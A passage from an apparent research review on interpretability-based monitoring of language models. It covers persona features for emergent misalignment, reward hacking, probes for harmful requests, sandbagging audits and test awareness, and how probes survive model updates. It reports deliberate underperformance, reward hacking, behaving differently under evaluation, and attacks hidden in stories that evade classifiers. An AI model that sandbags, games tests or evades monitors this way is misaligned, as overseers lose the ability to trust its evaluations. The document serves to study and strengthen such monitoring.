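The rise in the toxic-persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, the researchers had used some of the same models to find the feature, which makes this result weaker evidence. A grader that read answers to the 44 prompts also detected the misalignment. Some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

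The feature's main advantage over reading answers appeared when the researchers mixed good and bad training data. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

But each mixture produced a separate model, so the signal appeared at a lower share of bad data, not at an earlier point in one model's training. The models with 5% bad data may have had a tendency that the 44 prompts missed, or the feature may have given a false positive. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the models much more widely or following single models through training.

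An inspector also may not know which prompts would reveal a problem. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They acknowledge that their case was fairly simple, since they already knew the misbehavior and had prompts that produced it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. They compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the topic would cancel out. They then picked 25 to 39 features per model by their descriptions and steered models that had been trained on good advice. These are the results for the strongest feature in each model:

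| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Because the researchers chose how strongly to steer, these rates show only that the features can cause misalignment. About 20% of the chosen features could cause it, while random features that had shifted just as noticeably almost never did. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how strongly it affected behavior, so an inspector who looked only at the largest shifts could miss the features that affect behavior most.

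### Tracing the features to training data

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of text these features come from. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the researchers ranked one million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated a feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

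They then fine-tuned the models on these documents. For 21 of 23 features, training on the top 1,000 documents made the feature more active, but this didn't reliably make the models misaligned. Even when the researchers rewrote documents as questions and answers with the same content, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. A persona feature can therefore become more active without clear misalignment, though the incoherent answers make it hard to tell what the model would otherwise have done.

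A language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and models trained on these pairs gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with few incoherent ones. For Gemma 3, the rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents. So both the topics and the form of the training examples matter. The experiment doesn't identify the documents that originally taught the models these features, which would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining.

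### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model to do this on coding problems. The model scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than before this training.

Other tests, which also read only the model's outputs, found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature revealed a problem that the main test missed, but so did a broader set of text-based tests. The signal came from a model that had already learned to cheat, so this result doesn't show that the feature would have risen before the cheating began. Nor does it show that the feature can identify individual answers in which a model cheats.

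### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests score the user's prompt before the model answers. They predict whether someone is trying to misuse the model, not whether the model will comply.

Kramár and colleagues compared Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini against Gemini models that read the same prompts, which is a strong text-only baseline. They used a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

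| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary short requests flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed when hidden in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Best probe trained on short prompts | 2.50% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 23.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
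| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The simple linear probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts because it averages over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 90-token attack makes up only 0.01% of the tokens. The selected probe instead scores each window of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

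In Kramár and colleagues' results, the language models Flash and Pro have lower errors than a probe that the paper says outperforms all the language models. The differences are small and the error bars wide. The probes' clearest advantage is that they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. They may work best in combination with a language model. When the researchers used Flash for the 8% of requests on which the selected probe was least certain, the error fell below that of either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were again wide.

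At a rate of 100 attacks per million short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

Other probes have done far worse on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, they caught at most 31% and 43%, and sometimes almost none.

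Wang, Wei and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the familiar datasets, so those datasets barely test whether a probe recognizes harm. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. Rewording the harmless requests removed most of the false alarms.

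The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

This flaw may not affect every probe. The probes in these results each learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, while Google's training data also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of such questions in short prompts, and Flash flagged 14.1%. Varied training data seems able to reduce the reliance on surface patterns, but the story-based attacks show that a change of wording can still hide a harmful request.

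### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, could hide a dangerous ability during testing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to see whether inspectors could catch such models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners fine-tuned five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to find those two using transcripts, special prompts and deception probes.

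The inspectors classified only one of the five models correctly. They correctly flagged Oak, but missed Cedar and wrongly accused all three harmless models. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. One of the harmless models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, but the inspectors found its behavior suspicious.

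The inspectors had relied mainly on the text. The probes would have done somewhat better, because their deception scores were clearly higher for Cedar on many tests. They fell when Cedar received its password, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for whether its answers were correct. On tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to score Cedar as more deceptive when it played well than when it blundered.

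The probes failed on Oak, which got similar scores with and without its password. They also raised false alarms on Oak and a harmless model, because the opposing team had trained both to use double negatives and repeat answer options. The researchers tried probes trained specifically on underperformance after the contest, but these did no better.

The most useful method was fine-tuning the models on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the hidden ability in both Cedar and Oak. But it also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by ten percentage points. The inspectors still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time.

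Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal deliberate underperformance either. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a finding by Li and others that frontier models could underperform without alerting a monitor of their reasoning 16% to 36% of the time.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found a signal that comes before the wrong answer and helps cause it. They made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform on science questions by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting its average activations when underperforming from those when answering honestly. Then, while the model was underperforming, they reset its activations along this direction to the honest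 value at one layer.

Resetting the direction restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs. The median recovery was 96%, so if accuracy had fallen from 90% to 10%, the reset would bring it back to about 87%. The reset has to happen at the right layer because early layers write the signal and a later layer uses it to choose an answer. If the researchers reset the signal too early, the next layers write it again, and if they reset it too late, the model has already chosen an answer.

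The method failed on models with a different kind of lock, circuit breaking, which changes the representation in many directions across several layers. Tan and colleagues restored the ability in these models by inserting stored attention data from a prompt that contained the password.

This is good evidence that one direction can control underperformance, but it doesn't give an inspector a way to detect underperformance. To find the direction, the researchers needed examples of the same model both underperforming and answering honestly, and an inspector who had those examples would already know that the model underperforms.

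### Awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well only during tests has to tell tests from ordinary use, so an inspector who finds signs of test awareness may have reason not to trust the results. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* mentions linear probes that Nguyen and others trained in 2025 to detect this awareness in Llama 3.3 70B.

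A probe for test awareness needs careful controls because test prompts often have a recognizable style. The probe could respond to that style, as harmful-request probes respond to phrasing, whether or not the model treats the prompt as a test. To find out whether test awareness affects behavior, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether the model acts differently.

One model in Tan and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to train it to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a cue that it was being evaluated. Resetting the direction restored the model's ability in at least 10 of 15 runs, with the cue still in the prompt. But the direction may represent the decision to underperform rather than the recognition of a test, and the researchers had trained the model to connect the two.

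### How the signals compare

None of these studies shows that a global similarity score such as CKA predicts dangerous behavior. The signals that did predict it were particular directions or features. Researchers usually needed examples of the behavior, or a good guess about it, to find them.

A general measure of change is likely to raise false alarms. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained probes to tell an underperforming model from the original it came from. The probes also flagged about 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models, so they had learned to detect fine-tuning.

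| Behavior | Signal | Study | Score | Text-only comparison | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in sleeper agents | Probe built from yes-or-no answers | Anthropic | AUROC above 0.99 | None in the post | Strong for these models, which may be unusually easy |
| Hidden triggers of several kinds | Classifier on ten sparse features | Mahmoud and colleagues | Average AUROC of 0.60–0.81 | None; all baselines use internals | Moderate; fails on some kinds of backdoor |
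| Broad misalignment | Toxic-persona feature | Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Separates all the models compared | Graded answers also detect it, but not at 5% bad data | Strong that the feature affects behavior; weak that it gives early warning |
| Reward hacking | Toxic-persona feature | Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Raised in one model | 0% on the main test; other text-based tests found problems | Weak |
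| Harmful requests | Probe on the user's prompt | Kramár and colleagues | 2.50% weighted error | 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Strong for familiar attacks; weaker for disguised ones |
| Underperformance | Deception probe | Taylor and colleagues | Raised on one of two underperforming models, with false alarms | Inspectors relying mainly on text got one of five models right | Mixed |
| Underperformance | Direction between honest and underperforming activations | Tan and colleagues | Resetting it restored ability in 28 of 33 runs | Not a detection test | Strong that it affects behavior; not yet usable for detection |

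## Does a check that works on one model carry over to another?

Developers often update or replace their models, and they would like to keep using the same probes because building new ones takes labeled examples. Probes often still work after small updates, and a few work on unrelated models with some help. But they fail often enough that only a new test can show whether a particular probe still works. The test has to check both whether the new model's activations still contain the information and whether the model still uses it.

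### Two opposite errors

Take the earlier layer with two units. The first is 3 for chemistry prompts and −3 for cooking prompts, and the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses when the second unit is positive, and a probe raises an alarm on the same condition. Then someone changes the model:

| Change | Does the model still refuse harmful prompts? | What the probe flags |
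|---|---|---|
| The units swap places and the next layer adjusts | Yes | Every chemistry prompt, no cooking prompt |
| The second unit rises by 2 on every prompt and the next layer subtracts 2 | Yes | Every prompt |
| The next layer stops using the second unit | No | Exactly the harmful prompts, as before |

The first two changes are harmless, but both break the probe. After the swap, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5 because the information about harm now lies along another direction, where a new probe would find it. After the shift, the AUROC is still 1 and only the threshold needs to change.

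The last change causes the opposite error. The probe still detects harmful requests perfectly, but the model no longer acts on the signal, so a high score would wrongly suggest that the model will refuse.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case where two models use the same signal differently. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and a version fine-tuned for reasoning on the same text, and found the direction in each model that marks the moments shortly before backtracking. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as adding its own did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack.

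### From a model to its updated versions

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of old probes on updated models. Duan trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and applied the probes unchanged after 12 kinds of update to the models. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small adapter, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

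| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is free to move its representations.

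The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of probes for harmful requests and 8% of probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar. Some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handle personal information, which may partly explain the 57%. But fine-tuning on refusals left the probes for unsafe prompts fairly stable, so training a behavior doesn't necessarily break the related probe.

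AUROC can understate the loss. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage from heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had a chat successor and a reasoning successor, the latter fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in these successors. Yet the old probes' AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on new prompts from XSTest, the dataset used to train the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

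A rotation of this size should do little harm. If the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle θ leaves the probe with a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. A 30° rotation leaves 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. A 60° rotation would lower it to 0.77, and a 90° rotation to 0.5. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

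The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probe also came from XSTest, so Tsatsos may have chosen a property that survives training unusually well.

Sparse autoencoders also carry over better for some models than for others. As Tsatsos recounts, Kissane and others found in 2024 that one trained on a base Mistral model worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, but that the transfer worked poorly for a small Gemma model.

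### Reusing, realigning or retraining

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erasing it.

Realignment takes less work because it needs no labels. Duan ran the original and updated models on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all 111 by a lenient standard, which was recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. Recovery was often nearly complete. Probes for personal information originally scored 0.855 and had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the scores much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations.

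| Option | What it requires | Result after fine-tuning | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old probe | Nothing | Lost at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases | It fails without any warning |
| Realign the activations | Both models' activations on the same unlabeled prompts | Repaired all 111 cases | The map may be wrong for prompts unlike those used to fit it |
| Retrain the probe | Labeled examples for the new model | Typically recovered 98% of the loss | The new probe may learn a different shortcut |

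An inspector still needs labeled examples to know whether reuse or realignment worked. None of the three options shows that the updated model uses the information. In the toy example, all three would give a perfect probe even for the model that had stopped refusing.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting results from both the original probe and a retrained one before concluding that a representation has changed. If only the retrained probe works, the information has probably moved. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

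### Between model families

Separately trained models often have different numbers of units, so a probe trained on one model may not fit another. Using models of the same size doesn't help much. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than guessing.

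One way to make a probe work on more than one model is to describe each prompt by its relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchors. For each new prompt, the method joins the activations from all layers into one long list and measures the angle between that list and each anchor's list. Suppose a prompt is at 20° to one anchor and 70° to another. A second model with quite different activations may still give angles near 20° and 70°, and a probe that reads only the angles can then work on both. The new model has to process the anchors once, but it needs no labeled examples.

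These are AUROCs for probes that read angles. The first two columns are averages over a group of four or six models. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model outside the group.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Another model in the group | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| An unsafe reply (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
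| An unsafe reply (Toxic-chat prompts) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Whether a math solution will turn out correct | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The probes transferred impressively well within the group, though the losses were larger for detection rates at a 10% false positive rate. The safety probes did much worse on GPT-OSS, although the BeaverTails figure is uncertain because newer models gave few unsafe replies. The transferred math probe was close to chance on GPT-OSS even though the information was present, since a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79.

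Transfer also tended to fail when the new model was bad at the task. A probe trained on a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance.

Another approach is to learn a map between the two models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compares truthfulness scores for the attention heads of two unrelated models. Scores from a transferred probe correlated at only 0.10 with the second model's own scores, and at 0.31 after a rotation to align the two models. Transfer within a model family was stronger.

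Steering directions also partly carry over. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred them between models of different sizes within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, and they usually had effects similar to the originals. Chen and colleagues used a learned map to transfer directions that make a model answer in a particular language. This worked well for some languages but not others. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

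### Information a model contains and information it uses

A successful transfer shows that two models encode a property in compatible ways, but both might encode it without using it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much of what a probe reads affects the model's answer. They told a Gemma model to answer deceptively, asked it whether factual statements were true or false, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features.

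They then ranked the features twice, first by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe and then by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features changed 6% of the answers when the features ranked high only on the probe's list, and 1% when they were chosen at random. The model kept giving valid answers, so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

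The gap was smaller, at 12.2% and 8.5%, when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The changes also didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of 90 answers went from "True" to "False", whatever the correct answer was.

A probe can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

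Ablation and steering add evidence that a probe can't provide. Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a signal, and steering tests whether strengthening the signal is enough to produce the behavior, though it may do so in an unexpected way. When Al Zami and colleagues added their deceptive-persona direction to Llama's activations, the model's average score for disclosing a fact it had a reason to hide fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also sounded more like the deceptive characters, so the direction may have reduced disclosure by changing the model's speaking style.

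Moving activations between models has a similar problem. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) shows that a trained stitch can rely on activity in the first network that doesn't affect that network's own behavior. Grant instead looks for the parts of each network's activations that control its behavior, and tests whether the other network can use them.

### When an intervention opens an unused path

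An intervention can give a model activations that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the danger with a small network. It takes four activations (a, b, c, d), passes them to three ReLU units, and chooses class A if the units' total is above zero and class B otherwise:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5.
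- Unit 2 computes b − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes a + b − c − d.

Only four sets of activations occur naturally, two for each class. The researchers subtract the average for class B from the average for class A, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and add this direction to both class B cases:

| Case | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
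| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both outputs to A, but in the first case the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. That change therefore doesn't show how the network recognizes class A. When the researchers move the steered activations back into the range of natural class A activations, unit 3 switches off and the output stays at B.

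Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention push language models' activations outside their natural range. Many of these shifts don't affect the computation, so the results can still be right. The researchers recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts, because a change that seems harmless in one context may alter behavior in another.

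Researchers also disagree about what counts as a misleading path. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that a learned direction can work by activating a dormant pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that, in their own example, their test would also classify the one unit that really carries the signal as an illusion.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Some methods search for a direction in a model's activations and copy only the part along that direction from one run into another. This often changes the output more than copying the entire activation vector would. In one small Qwen model, copying along a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole vector.

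Copying part of a vector can have a larger effect than copying all of it, because the rest of the vector can push the other way. If one part adds 6 to a logit and the rest subtracts 2, copying everything adds only 4. A method trained to maximize its effect will pick out the part that adds 6 and leave out what normally offsets it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the effect of the full input change, most of the excess disappeared. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so it is a fair reference for what the network itself does at that point.

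### Controls for a good test

Each of these controls rules out one way a detector can look better than it is. The first four examples come from Al Zami and colleagues' tests of lie detectors, and the last two from Tsatsos.

| Control | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Many directions would score well on this dataset | On lies about hazardous knowledge, one random direction in 40 had an AUROC above 0.926 |
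| Fixed wording | The detector responds to the words of the reply | On identical replies from Llama, persona directions did no better than the best random directions |
| The base model reads the fine-tuned model's transcript | The text alone produces the signal | A direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the base model |
| Held-out kinds of behavior | The detector works only on familiar data | On Gemma, a detector that beat a standard probe across the main datasets scored 0.625 on new lies, and the probe 0.932 |
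| A threshold fixed in advance | Researchers chose the threshold to suit the test | A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset caught 19–34% in another |
| A text-only baseline | Reading the prompt would work as well | The probes' lead over a text classifier was 0.15–0.20 on one dataset and 0.03–0.20 on another |

The base-model control is useful because both models process the same words. In the example, a fine-tuned Llama model denied knowing the user's gender. The direction separated lies from honest answers much better in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, which suggests that the signal comes from the fine-tuned model's internal state.

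One control is seldom enough, though. The same direction scored only a few hundredths higher than random directions, and it scored 0.440, worse than guessing, on a Mistral model trained to tell the same lie.

Tests across models need these controls too, because prompts for lies and honest answers may differ in the same superficial way for every model. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen also worked on two other model families. When the prompts were matched for length, transfer between families held up in only two of the three tested.

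### What a passed check supports, and when to repeat it

Passing these tests is evidence that a probe detects a stated share of bad cases at a stated false positive rate, but only on this version of the model, for this kind of behavior, and on inputs like those in the test. Ablation or steering can also provide evidence that the signal affects the behavior. A low score on a new input doesn't show that the model lacks the property, since the probe may be reading a direction that no longer encodes it.

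Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning, even with a small adapter, and spot-checking them after quantization. When there are too many to retest at once, information available before the update can help predict which are most likely to fail. A probe also needs a new test when it moves to another model family or must detect a new kind of behavior. New types of prompt require at least a new threshold. Optimizing a model against an internal monitor can also weaken the monitor's signal while the behavior persists, so a score from before such training is no longer good evidence that the monitor works.

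Repeating a check on a new model takes more work for some properties than for others. Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on the request, so an inspector can reuse the same labeled prompts for each model. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, so the inspector has to label each new model's answers separately.
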